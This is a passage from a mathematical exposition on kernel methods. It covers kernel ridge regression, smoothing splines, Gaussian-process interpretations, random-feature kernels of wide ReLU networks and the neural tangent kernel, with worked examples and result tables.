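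If the penalty depends on something other than the norm, the argument fails in a different way, because adding h may lower the penalty. For example, penalising ‖f − f₀‖², where f₀ is a prior guess, gives a solution equal to f₀ plus a sum of kernel functions. Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil proved in 2009 that, among differentiable penalties, only non-decreasing functions of the norm give the representer theorem for every data set. Norms that do not come from an inner product, such as total variation, have no orthogonal decomposition and need their own representer theorems.

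The loss must also depend on f only through the n predictions. If it included an average of (f − g)² over all inputs for some target g, then h would affect the loss, and n terms would generally not be enough. Wahba allows the n predictions to be replaced by any continuous linear measurements of f, such as integrals or, in a smooth enough space, derivatives. Each k(·, xᵢ) is then replaced by the function obtained by applying the measurement to the kernel. Wahba's example is a map of female lung cancer rates in Wisconsin, where each observation is an average of f over a county. A requirement such as f ≥ 0 everywhere involves infinitely many points, so Wahba imposes it on a finite grid, which adds at most one term per grid point.

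### Kernel ridge regression

With squared loss and the penalty λ‖f‖², the representer theorem leaves the problem of minimising

‖y − Ka‖² + λaᵀKa

over the coefficients a. Its gradient is 2K((K + λI)a − y), which is zero when a = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Writing k(x, X) for the row of values k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ), the fitted function is

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression. If the loss is averaged over the data instead of summed, nλ replaces λ in the formula. A direct solution takes O(n³) operations, whereas Reinsch's algorithm for the cubic spline takes O(n).

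The fitted values are K(K + λI)⁻¹y. This formula multiplies the component of y along each eigenvector of K by κ/(κ + λ), where κ is the eigenvalue, so it shrinks the components with small eigenvalues most. In the running example with the kernel min(x, x′) and λ = 1, the coefficients at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 6/13, 5/13 and −4/13, and the fitted values are 0.54, 0.62 and 0.31, against data of 1, 1 and 0.

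As λ tends to zero with K invertible, the formula becomes

f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y,

the interpolating function with the smallest norm, whose square is yᵀK⁻¹y. This is the ridgeless limit. If K is not invertible, its pseudo-inverse takes the place of K⁻¹, and the limit is the smallest-norm function among those with the least squared error.

### The smoothing spline as a kernel method

As λ grows, kernel ridge regression shrinks the fit to zero, whereas the smoothing spline tends to the least-squares line. The reason is that ∫ f″² dx is only a seminorm on H², since straight lines cost nothing. To recover a kernel, separate the line from the rest. On an interval starting at 0,

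f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫₀ˣ (x − u)f″(u) du.

The last term belongs to the space of functions with f(0) = f′(0) = 0, where ∫ f″² du is a genuine squared norm. The ReLU features (x − u)₊ give the kernel of that space:

k(s, t) = ∫ (s − u)₊(t − u)₊ du = s²t/2 − s³/6 for s ≤ t,

with u running over the interval and s and t swapped when s > t.

The representer theorem has a version for problems with an unpenalised part, which Wahba states for any finite-dimensional space of free functions. Kimeldorf and Wahba developed this approach to splines in *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes* (1971). For the cubic spline, the minimiser is

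f(x) = d₀ + d₁x + Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x),

and its coefficients solve

(K + λI)a + Td = y, Tᵀa = 0,

where row i of T is (1, xᵢ). The solution is unique as long as the data contain at least two different inputs. The condition Tᵀa = 0 means that the coefficients aᵢ and the products aᵢxᵢ both sum to zero, as with the cubed distances earlier.

On the four points with λ = 0, the solution is a = (−1.2, 1.2, 1.2, −1.2) and d = (0, 1.2). At x = 1 this gives 1.2 + 1.2(1/3 + 5/6 − 4/3) = 1, which matches the data. The penalty is aᵀKa = aᵀy = 2.4, which agrees with the direct calculation.

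Wahba writes the kernel differently. On [0, 1] it is k₂(s)k₂(t) − k₄(|s − t|), where

k₂(t) = (t² − t + 1/6)/2 and k₄(t) = (t⁴ − 2t³ + t² − 1/30)/24.

Here the penalised part of f and its slope both average zero over the interval, instead of being zero at the left end. This moves a straight line between the penalised and unpenalised parts of f without changing the fitted curve.

### The Bayesian reading

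Kernel ridge regression also has a probabilistic derivation. A Gaussian process is a random function F whose values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Suppose F has mean zero and covariance k(x, x′) between F(x) and F(x′), and the data are yᵢ = F(xᵢ) + εᵢ, with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The data then have covariance matrix K + σ²I, and their covariances with F(x) form the row k(x, X). The standard formula for a conditional Gaussian mean gives

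E[F(x) | y] = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression with λ = σ². Kimeldorf and Wahba established the correspondence in 1970. For a smoothing spline, the prior is the sum of a Gaussian process with the kernel s²t/2 − s³/6 and a random straight line whose intercept and slope have variances that tend to infinity. Weinert and Kailath (1974), in *Stochastic Interpretations and Recursive Algorithms for Spline Functions*, used a probabilistic interpretation to compute splines one data point at a time, which suits data that arrive in sequence.

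The Bayesian version also supplies a variance for F(x) given the data,

k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x),

where k(X, x) is the row k(x, X) written as a column. Without noise, its square root has a meaning that involves no probability. Kanagawa and colleagues show that it equals the largest error that the smallest-norm interpolating function can make at x when the true function has norm at most 1.

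The kernel min(x, x′) is the covariance of Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent increments. Given exact data at our four points, the path has mean 1 and standard deviation ½ at x = 1.5. This standard deviation is also the largest error that interpolation can make at x = 1.5 for a function of norm at most 1. The small tent between x = 1 and x = 2 attains this error. It has norm 1 and is zero at every data point, so its interpolant is zero everywhere and misses its peak by ½.

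### Why draws from the prior are rougher than the RKHS

It is tempting to conclude that the Gaussian process produces functions from the RKHS. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, it almost surely does not. In terms of the eigenfunctions, a draw is

F = Σᵢ Zᵢ√μᵢ·eᵢ,

where the Zᵢ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Term i contributes Zᵢ² to the squared RKHS norm, and Zᵢ² averages 1, so the first N terms have an expected squared norm of N. The sum grows without limit.

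Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this is not a proof, because the series converges to F only in mean square, which is weaker than convergence in the RKHS norm. The rigorous argument uses Driscoll's theorem, which applies when the draws are continuous. A draw lies in a given larger RKHS with probability 0 or 1. If that RKHS has the same eigenfunctions with eigenvalues γᵢ, the probability is 1 exactly when Σᵢ μᵢ/γᵢ is finite. For the kernel's own RKHS every ratio is 1, so the sum is infinite and the probability is 0.

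The criterion also shows how much rougher draws are than functions in the RKHS. For periodic functions of one input with Sobolev order 2, μᵢ falls like 1/i⁴, and for a space of order r, γᵢ falls like 1/i²ʳ. The sum of μᵢ/γᵢ is finite only if r < 3/2, so draws are half an order rougher. With d inputs and a Matérn kernel, they are d/2 orders rougher.

| Kernel | Inputs | Sobolev order of the RKHS | Draws lie in H^s for |
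|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, x′) | 1 | 1 | s < 1/2 |
| Cubic-spline kernel | 1 | 2 | s < 3/2 |
| Matérn, α = 1/2 | 3 | 2 | s < 1/2 |
| Matérn, α = 5/2 | 3 | 4 | s < 5/2 |

The posterior mean is still always in the RKHS, because it is a finite sum of kernel functions. Averaging over all the paths that agree with the data cancels their roughness. For Brownian motion with exact data, every path is jagged at all scales, but their average is a straight line between neighbouring data points.

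Assuming that f* has a small RKHS norm is therefore different from assuming that it is a typical draw from the prior, but the difference matters less for estimation. Kanagawa and colleagues review results showing that kernel ridge regression with λ = σ² still approaches f* at the fastest possible rate as n grows when f* has the same finite smoothness as the draws, and so is too rough for the RKHS.

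## Wide networks with a random hidden layer

Kernel ridge regression needs features that stay fixed during training. A network with one hidden layer has such features if we draw its hidden weights and biases at random, leave them unchanged, and train only the output weights. (Training the hidden weights too leads to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel.) Write the network as

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m,

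where σ is the activation function, for example the ReLU, and the pairs (wⱼ, bⱼ) are independent draws from one distribution. Training minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖v‖².

### From random features to a kernel

This is ridge regression with the features σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)/√m, so the solution is kernel ridge regression with the kernel

kₘ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)σ(wⱼ·x′ + bⱼ).

For fixed x and x′ this is an average of m independent terms with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers it tends to its expected value as m grows:

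k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b)σ(w·x′ + b)].

This is the random-feature kernel. The prediction at x depends on the kernel only through its values among the n data points and between those points and x. There are finitely many such values, so they converge together, and the prediction tends to k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y. The same holds for the ridgeless fit if K is invertible.

The factor 1/√m keeps the kernel from growing with the width. Without it, kₘ would be m times larger, and a fixed λ would smooth less as we added units.

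In the limit, a function v(w, b) replaces the list of output weights. Rosasco writes the infinitely wide network as

f(x) = ∫ v(w, b)σ(w·x + b) dτ(w, b),

where τ is the distribution of the hidden weights. The squared RKHS norm of f is the smallest value of ∫ v² dτ among all v that produce f.

### The untrained network as a Gaussian process

Now suppose we also draw the output weights independently at random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and do no training. At any input x, f(x) is a sum of m independent terms divided by √m, so by the central limit theorem its distribution tends to a Gaussian as m grows. The same argument applies jointly to the values at any finite set of inputs, so the untrained network tends to a Gaussian process. The network's covariance E[f(x)f(x′)] is exactly k(x, x′) at every width, because the products of different output weights average to zero.

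Radford Neal proved this in work published as a book in 1996. In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, C. K. I. Williams points out that Neal proved that a limit exists but did not give its covariance function. Williams calculates that function for certain activation functions and weight distributions, which makes it possible to predict with an infinite network in O(n³) operations.

If the noise has variance λ, training with the penalty λ‖v‖² gives the average of these random functions conditional on the data. This follows from the Bayesian interpretation of kernel ridge regression.

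With one input and hidden weights of +1 or −1, the slope of the untrained network jumps by vⱼ/√m at the kink of unit j, like the steps of a random walk. As m grows, the slope becomes a Brownian path. The limiting function has a continuous slope but no second derivative, so it is too rough for the RKHS of the same kernel, as expected from the general result about draws.

### One input: the kernel

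In the 2023 paper on splines and wide networks, Bach works out the kernel for ReLU units with one input, where w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, b is uniform on [−R, R], and the inputs lie in the same interval. A unit with w = 1 computes (x − u)₊ with its kink at u = −b, and a unit with w = −1 computes (u − x)₊ with its kink at u = b. The kink is uniform on [−R, R] in both cases, so

k(x, x′) = (1/4R) ∫ [(x − u)₊(x′ − u)₊ + (u − x)₊(u − x′)₊] du,

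with u running from −R to R. If the kink lies to the left of both inputs, the first product equals (x − u)(x′ − u) and the second is zero. If it lies to the right of both, the second product has that value and the first is zero. If it lies between them, both are zero. The integral is therefore that of (x − u)(x′ − u) over the whole interval, minus its integral over the gap between x and x′. The first of these is 2R³/3 + 2Rxx′ and the second is −|x − x′|³/6. Dividing by 4R gives

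k(x, x′) = R²/6 + xx′/2 + |x − x′|³/(24R).

At x = x′ = 0 every unit outputs b₊, whatever the sign of w. The mean of its square is (1/2R) ∫₀ᴿ b² db = R²/6, which matches the formula.

At the same point, we can calculate how quickly kₘ converges as the width m grows. The square of b₊ has standard deviation 0.27R², about 1.6 times its mean, so kₘ(0, 0) has a typical relative error of 1.6/√m, or 1.6% with 10,000 units.

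The representer theorem implies that the limiting fit is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ). Each function is a cubic on either side of xᵢ and has a continuous second derivative there, so the fit is a cubic spline with knots at the data points. A finite network approximates this spline by combining many small kinks at random locations independent of the data.

### One input: the penalty

The norm explains which cubic spline we get. Write

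f(x) = (1/4R) ∫ [p(u)(x − u)₊ + q(u)(u − x)₊] du,

where p and q are the output weights of the units that rise to the right and to the left. The squared norm is the smallest possible value of (1/4R) ∫ (p² + q²) du. Differentiating f twice gives f″ = (p + q)/(4R), so p = 2Rf″ + c and q = 2Rf″ − c for some function c, and the cost becomes

2R ∫ f″² du + (1/2R) ∫ c² du.

Since (x − u)₊ − (u − x)₊ = x − u, the function c only ever adds a straight line to f. It has to supply whatever line the curvature leaves over. If we write

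f(x) = A + Bx + ½ ∫ f″(u)|x − u| du,

that line is A + Bx. The cheapest c that produces it is itself linear in u, and the result is

‖f‖² = 2R ∫ f″² dx + 4B² + 12A²/R².

In terms of values at the ends of the interval, 2B = f′(R) + f′(−R) and 2A = f(R) + f(−R) − Rf′(R) + Rf′(−R). The last term is therefore 3/R² times the square of 2A. Bach's paper has 3/(2R²), but its derivation leads to 3/R². We can confirm this with k(·, 0), whose squared norm must equal k(0, 0) = R²/6. With the coefficient 3/R², its curvature term and A term are each R²/12, and its B term is zero.

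The smoothing spline does not penalise straight lines, but here the penalty on a line a + bx is 4b² + 12a²/R². The fit therefore shrinks to zero as λ grows, and adding a constant to every training output changes the shape of the curve as well as its height.

The running example shows the size of the effect. We centre its inputs on zero by subtracting 1.5, and let λ tend to zero. The table also includes four points at the same inputs with every output equal to 1, for which the interpolating natural spline is flat.

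| Range of biases | Running example, value at the middle | Four outputs of 1, value at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1.5 | 1.188 | 1.021 |
| R = 3 | 1.154 | 1.002 |
| R → ∞ (natural spline) | 1.15 | 1 |

With R = 1.5, the flat line has squared norm 5.33, while a slightly wavy curve through the same four points has squared norm 3.33. As R grows, the penalty on the line becomes negligible next to 2R ∫ f″² dx, and the fit approaches the natural cubic spline.

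If the kinks are not uniformly distributed, the penalty on curvature varies with position. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How Implicit Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, prove that, for one-dimensional inputs and fairly general losses, the penalty is a weighted integral of f″², with smaller weights where the kinks are denser. They also show that for squared loss, gradient descent on the output weights, stopped early, gives approximately a smoothing spline.

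### Several inputs

For d inputs in a ball of radius R, Bach draws w uniformly from the unit sphere and b uniformly from [−R, R]. Along each direction w, the unit is a one-input unit applied to the number w·x. The kernel is therefore the average over w of the one-input kernel at w·x and w·x′:

k(x, x′) = R²/6 + x·x′/(2d) + C‖x − x′‖³/(24R).

Here C is the average of |w₁|³, where w₁ is one coordinate of w. It equals 1 when the input has one dimension, about 0.42 when it has two and ¼ when it has three.

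Duchon's splines with derivatives of order (d + 3)/2 also use cubed distance. Accordingly, Bach proves that the RKHS is the Sobolev space of that order on the ball. The RKHS and Sobolev norms agree only up to constant factors, and Bach has no explicit bound for one of the constants.

Other weight distributions can give quite different formulas for the same space. If w and b are standard Gaussian, the kernel is

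k(x, x′) = (1/2π) ‖z‖‖z′‖ (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ),

where z is x with an extra coordinate equal to 1, z′ is the same for x′, and φ is the angle between z and z′. For (w, b) uniform on the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions, which only rescales this kernel, Liu, Mao and Xu (2025), in *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function*, prove that the RKHS on a bounded domain is again the Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2.

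This space is small when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, its functions must have square-integrable derivatives up to order 6.5. A single ReLU unit has a kink and lies in H^s only for s below 3/2, so it isn't in the RKHS for any d. In the finite network, reproducing one hidden unit at full size takes an output weight of √m, which adds m to ‖v‖², and this grows without limit as the network widens. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if the hidden weights spread evenly over the sphere, the functions such networks can approach while ‖v‖ stays bounded are exactly those in the Sobolev space.

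Draws from the Gaussian process are d/2 orders less smooth than functions in the RKHS, so untrained infinite networks lie in H^s for s below 3/2, whatever the number of inputs. A single unit has the same smoothness.

### How the kink determines the smoothness

The same calculation works for other powers of the ReLU, σ(z) = (z₊)^α, where α = 0 gives a step function that jumps from 0 to 1.

| Activation | Distance term, one input | Penalised derivative, one input | Sobolev order, d inputs |
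|---|---|---|---|
| Step (α = 0) | −\|x − x′\|/(4R) | first | (d + 1)/2 |
| ReLU (α = 1) | \|x − x′\|³/(24R) | second | (d + 3)/2 |
| Squared ReLU (α = 2) | −\|x − x′\|⁵/(120R) | third | (d + 5)/2 |

The step function is the easiest case. For one-dimensional inputs, its kernel is the probability that a random unit outputs 1 at both x and x′. The two outputs differ only if the step falls between the inputs, which has probability |x − x′|/(2R). If they are equal, they are both 1 with probability ½. The kernel is therefore ½ − |x − x′|/(4R).

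For any α, the units with kinks outside the gap between x and x′ contribute a polynomial, and the units with kinks inside it contribute the distance term. The gap has length r = |x − x′|, and the product of two powers inside it has size about r^(2α), so the distance term is proportional to r^(2α + 1). This odd power of r is the only part of the kernel that is not smooth.

The Sobolev order of the norm follows from the kernel's Fourier transform. Along its own direction w, a unit's transform falls like 1/|ω|^(α + 1) at high frequencies, and the kernel contains the square of this. Averaging over all directions spreads the square over a sphere of radius ‖ω‖, whose area grows like ‖ω‖^(d − 1), so the kernel's transform falls like 1/‖ω‖^(2α + d + 1). The squared norm weights |f̂|² by the reciprocal of the kernel's transform, so the Sobolev order is half the exponent, α + (d + 1)/2.

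The activation function's growth away from its kink does not affect which functions the RKHS contains. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026) prove this in *Beyond ReLU* for activation functions that are infinitely smooth except at zero. Let s be the order of the lowest derivative that jumps at zero, counting the function itself as order 0. For Gaussian weights and biases and inputs on a d-dimensional sphere, the RKHS is the Sobolev space of order d/2 + s + ½. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, has s = 1 and so gives the same space as ReLU. CELU, which joins an exponential curve to a straight line with matching slope, has s = 2 and gives a space of smoother functions.

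If the activation function is smooth, like tanh or GELU, the RKHS lies inside every Sobolev space but contains all polynomials. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree p, however, a network with one hidden layer can represent only polynomials of degree at most p.

Holzmüller and Schölpple also find that extra random layers do not change the Sobolev order when s is finite and at least 1. With step functions, however, the order falls from d/2 + 1/2 with one hidden layer to d/2 + 1/4 with two, and each further layer halves the excess over d/2.

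### How many units the kernel needs

A finite network can also be used to approximate its kernel. With m hidden units, we solve for m unknowns and avoid the n-by-n kernel matrix, which saves computation when m is much smaller than n. The usual alternative is random Fourier features, which are waves cos(ωx + b) with the frequency ω drawn according to the kernel's Fourier transform. Both sets of features have the same limiting kernel, but one can need far more features than the other to approximate it closely.

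Bach compares the two kinds of random features for one-dimensional inputs and the step-function kernel. The 20 inputs are drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and the outputs are random. The error is the distance between the smallest-norm interpolating function built from m random features and the one built from the exact kernel, averaged over 20 sets of inputs. The network features give the smaller error.

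The leverage score of a feature g is the average over x of g(x) times (Σ + λI)⁻¹g(x), where Σ is the operator that averages functions against the kernel. In the theory, the number of features needed for accuracy λ is proportional to the largest leverage score, up to logarithmic factors. For a very fast wave, Σg is almost zero, so the inverse multiplies g by nearly 1/λ and the score approaches 1/(2λ). For step functions, the largest score grows only like 1/√λ. Ignoring constants, λ = 0.0001 therefore requires about 10,000 waves or 100 steps. The proof covers only this one-input case, although Bach reports that random Fourier features behave similarly in experiments with Matérn kernels.

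Liu and colleagues bound the error for ReLU units with any number of inputs. If f is in the Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2, and we choose the best output weights for m random hidden units, the root-mean-square error shrinks like

(m/log m)^(−(d + 3)/(2d)).

This rate is close to 1/m² for one input and 1/m for three, and approaches the slower 1/√m as the number of inputs d grows. Evenly spread hidden weights achieve the same rate without the logarithm. Liu and colleagues therefore credit the success of random weights to their nearly even spread, not to randomness itself.

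### Neural Splines: fitting surfaces in three dimensions

A laser scanner records points on an object's surface, often with the direction perpendicular to the surface (the normal) at each one. *Neural Splines* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the surface as the set where a function f of three inputs equals zero. The method chooses the f with the smallest norm in the RKHS of the ReLU random-feature kernel, subject to f(xᵢ) = 0 and a gradient equal to the normal at each point xᵢ. Each point gives one equation for the value and three for the gradient.

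The representer theorem covers gradient conditions only if the gradient at a point varies continuously with f. This requires a Sobolev order above d/2 + 1, where d is the number of inputs. For three inputs the order must exceed 2.5, so the ReLU kernel, which has order 3, qualifies, but the step-function kernel, which has order 2, does not.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on 260 shapes from the ShapeNet collection, with 1,024 points per shape. The overlap score is the volume shared by the true and reconstructed shapes divided by the volume of their union, so 1 is perfect. The Chamfer distance measures how far apart the two surfaces are. The run times come from a separate test on five noisy scans.

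| Method | Mean overlap | Mean Chamfer distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Average run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Splines | 0.897 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| SIREN (trained network with sine activations) | 0.827 | 10.3 | 599 |
| Fourier feature network (trained) | 0.822 | 9.1 | 338 |
| Biharmonic spline | 0.825 | 11.1 | not measured |
| Screened Poisson reconstruction | 0.634 | 22.2 | 1.6 |

The ShapeNet comparison favours the competing methods in one respect, because Williams and colleagues tuned the settings of several of them for each shape but did not tune their own method, Neural Splines. On the noisy scans, where they did tune its smoothing, Neural Splines had the lowest or joint-lowest Chamfer distance on four of the five objects.

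The biharmonic spline uses the kernel term ‖x − x′‖, as does a network of step functions with three inputs. Its lower score is consistent with the extra smoothness of the ReLU kernel being helpful, but the comparison does not isolate that effect because the biharmonic method also has no gradient conditions. It instead uses the normals to place additional points just inside and outside the surface.

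Williams and colleagues used Gaussian hidden weights in their main experiments because the formulas are simpler. The mean overlap was 0.922 with Gaussian weights and 0.917 with uniform biases, the counterpart of the cubic spline. For a scene of 9 million points, they divided the space into 512 cells and fitted each one separately, using at most 15,000 kernel centres per cell. The reconstruction took an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

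## The neural tangent kernel and the functions it favours

Training usually changes the hidden weights as well as the output weights, so the features σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) also change and the argument for random features no longer applies. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a very wide network still trains as a kernel method, with a kernel that comes from the gradients of the output with respect to all the parameters.

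### From gradients to a kernel

Let θ₀ be the starting parameters. Near θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is a linear model in the displacement θ − θ₀. Its features are the partial derivatives of the output, one for each parameter, and they do not change as θ moves. As with any fixed features, the kernel is their dot product:

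k(x, x′) = ∇f_θ₀(x)·∇f_θ₀(x′).

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

The same kernel appears without any approximation in the equation for the outputs during training. Take the training error L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where the factor ½ only changes the unit of time. Gradient flow moves the parameters at the rate

dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, which is

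df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ kₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here kₜ is the kernel at the current parameters. If the output at xᵢ is too high, training lowers it there and also at every x where kₜ(x, xᵢ) is positive. This equation holds for any differentiable model of any width, but it is hard to solve because kₜ changes with θ. It is simpler in a very wide network because the initial kernel is an average over many random units, which makes it close to a fixed function, and training barely changes it.

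### Why the kernel stays fixed

A kernel of this type is constant exactly when the model is linear in its parameters, so the question is how much the model curves. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, answer it with the second derivatives. Their simplest case has one input, a smooth activation such as tanh, and output weights fixed at +1 or −1, so that training changes only the hidden weights:

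f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼx).

The derivative with respect to wⱼ is vⱼσ′(wⱼx)x/√m. There are m of these derivatives, each of order 1/√m, so the gradient has length of order 1. Each derivative depends on only one hidden weight, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Its entries are vⱼσ″(wⱼx)x²/√m, which are of order 1/√m. A diagonal matrix multiplies a vector's length by at most its largest entry in absolute value, so if the parameters move a distance D, the gradient changes by at most about D/√m, and so does the kernel.

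The distance D does not shrink as the network widens. Changing the output at x by a given amount requires a move of at least that amount divided by the largest gradient length. Training spreads this move over all the units, so with 10,000 hidden units each weight moves by about 0.01, but the total distance is still about 1. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the common explanation that the kernel is constant because the weights barely move. Linearity depends on the total distance, and the kernel stays fixed because the curvature vanishes.

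Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel stays constant during training for networks of any depth. They assume a factor of one over the square root of the width in every layer, independent standard Gaussian starting values, and an activation function with a bounded second derivative. They take the widths to infinity one layer at a time. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that an infinitely wide network trains exactly as its first-order Taylor expansion does.

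The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so it needs a separate argument. The derivative of a ReLU unit is a step function, which changes at x only if wⱼ·x + bⱼ changes sign. Each weight moves by only about 1/√m, so the sign can change only in units where wⱼ·x + bⱼ starts within about that distance of zero. These make up a fraction of order 1/√m of the units. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of this kind to prove error bounds for ReLU networks of finite width.

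Width alone doesn't keep the kernel constant. If the network's final output passes through a non-linear function g, the second derivatives of g(f) include g″(f) times the outer product of the gradient of f with itself. That term stays of order 1 at every width, so the kernel still changes during training. Liu and colleagues find that a narrow layer in the middle of a wide network also destroys the network's near-linearity in its parameters, even if that layer is itself linear. A constant kernel also depends on the factor 1/√m, since dividing by m instead, with a correspondingly larger learning rate, allows the features to change. However, training can succeed without a constant kernel. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks whose kernel changes substantially but for which gradient descent provably reaches zero training error.

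### The solution in closed form

With a fixed kernel, the vector u of outputs at the n data points satisfies du/dt = −(1/n)K(u − y). If the network's output starts at zero, then u(t) = (I − exp(−Kt/n))y. Substituting this into the equation for f(x) and integrating over time gives

fₜ(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt/n))y.

The matrix exponential multiplies each eigenvector of K by exp(−κt/n), where κ is its eigenvalue. By time t the network has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−κt/n) of the component of y along that eigenvector. Kernel ridge regression fits a fraction κ/(κ + λ), which behaves similarly if λ is about n/t. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, since the network fits the components with small eigenvalues last and these are often the noisier ones. If K is invertible, the exponential vanishes as t grows and fₜ tends to k(x, X)K⁻¹y, which is ridgeless kernel regression.

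A network with independent random weights does not start at zero. Its starting function f₀ adds the term

f₀(x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)

to the fully trained function, where f₀(X) lists the starting values at the data. This term is zero at every data point and random elsewhere, so two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights disagree between the points. El Khoury and colleagues avoid it with a mirrored start, in which every hidden unit has a twin with the same hidden weights and the opposite output weight. The outputs of each pair cancel, and the limiting kernel stays the same because it depends only on the squares of the output weights.

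### The kernel of a ReLU network

For the one-hidden-layer network, the derivatives with respect to the output weight, hidden weights and bias of unit j are

σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)/√m, vⱼσ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)x/√m and vⱼσ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)/√m.

If the output weights start with variance 1, multiplying the derivatives at x and x′ and summing over the units gives, in the limit,

k_NTK(x, x′) = k_σ(x, x′) + (x·x′ + 1)k_σ′(x, x′).

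Here k_σ is the random-feature kernel, and k_σ′ is the same average with σ′ in place of σ. For the ReLU, σ′ is a step function, so k_σ′ is the step-function kernel. With standard Gaussian hidden weights and biases,

k_NTK(x, x′) = (1/2π) ‖z‖‖z′‖ (sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ),

where z and z′ are the inputs with an extra coordinate equal to 1 and φ is the angle between them. The random-feature kernel has the same formula without the 2.

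With one input, hidden weights of ±1 and biases uniform on [−R, R], the step-function kernel found earlier gives

k_NTK(x, x′) = R²/6 + xx′/2 + |x − x′|³/(24R) + (1 + xx′)(½ − |x − x′|/(4R)).

We can use this to follow training on the four points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), again with the inputs shifted to centre them on zero. With R = 1.5 and a mirrored start, the closed-form solution gives these outputs, where x is in the original coordinates.

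| Time t | Output at x = 0 and 3 | Output at x = 1 and 2 | Output at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.242 | 0.610 | 0.616 |
| 16 | 0.041 | 0.937 | 0.974 |
| ∞ (limit) | 0 | 1 | 1.043 |

The network first raises all four outputs by similar amounts and only later bends the curve down at the ends. Because the data are symmetric, only two eigenvectors of K matter, with eigenvalues 4.17 and 0.605. If we trained only the output weights, the eigenvalues would be 2.20 and 0.076, and the slower component would take eight times as long to fit. The final value in the middle is 1.043, compared with 1.188 for the random-feature kernel with the same starting weights.

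### Why the NTK is rougher

The NTK contains the random-feature kernel's |x − x′|³ term and also a term in |x − x′|, which comes from the step functions and gives k_NTK(·, x′) a corner at x′. The Gaussian formula has the same corner, because for small angles the factor sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ is 2π − φ plus terms in φ² and higher, whereas the first odd power of φ in the random-feature kernel is φ³.

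These odd powers determine how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. On the circle, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, point out that a kink's Fourier coefficients fall like 1/k² with frequency k, so the NTK's eigenvalues fall at that rate. The random-feature kernel's eigenvalues fall like 1/k⁴.

On a d-dimensional sphere (the unit vectors with d + 1 coordinates), the kernel's eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials whose degree k corresponds to frequency. The squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by its eigenvalue, so if the eigenvalues decay as a power of k, the Sobolev order is half the exponent of that decay.

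| | Trained parameters | Eigenvalue at frequency k | Function space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-feature kernel | output weights | 1/k^(d + 3) | H^((d + 3)/2) |
| NTK | all | 1/k^(d + 1) | H^((d + 1)/2) |

The NTK and the random-feature kernel both favour slowly varying functions, but the NTK penalises fast variation less. On the circle, a wave of frequency 10 has about 100 times the squared NTK norm of a wave of frequency 1 with the same amplitude. For the random-feature kernel, the factor is about 10,000. The same ratios apply to training time, because gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/μ to learn an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, contrast this with the Gaussian kernel, for which the time grows exponentially with frequency.

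El Khoury and colleagues prove the corresponding result for inputs that do not lie on a sphere. The NTK of a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian biases has the space H^((d + 1)/2) on any bounded region of d-dimensional space with a reasonably regular boundary.

With one input, the NTK's space is H¹, which contains the smooth curve, the straight-line joins and the tent. The random-feature kernel's space contains only the smooth curve. A single ReLU unit has a finite NTK norm with one input but an infinite norm with two or more, because the unit lies in H^s only for s below 3/2.

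### Depth and the Laplace kernel

For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the kernel one layer at a time. On the unit sphere let u = x·x′ = cos φ, and define

κ₀(u) = 1 − φ/π and κ₁(u) = (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/π.

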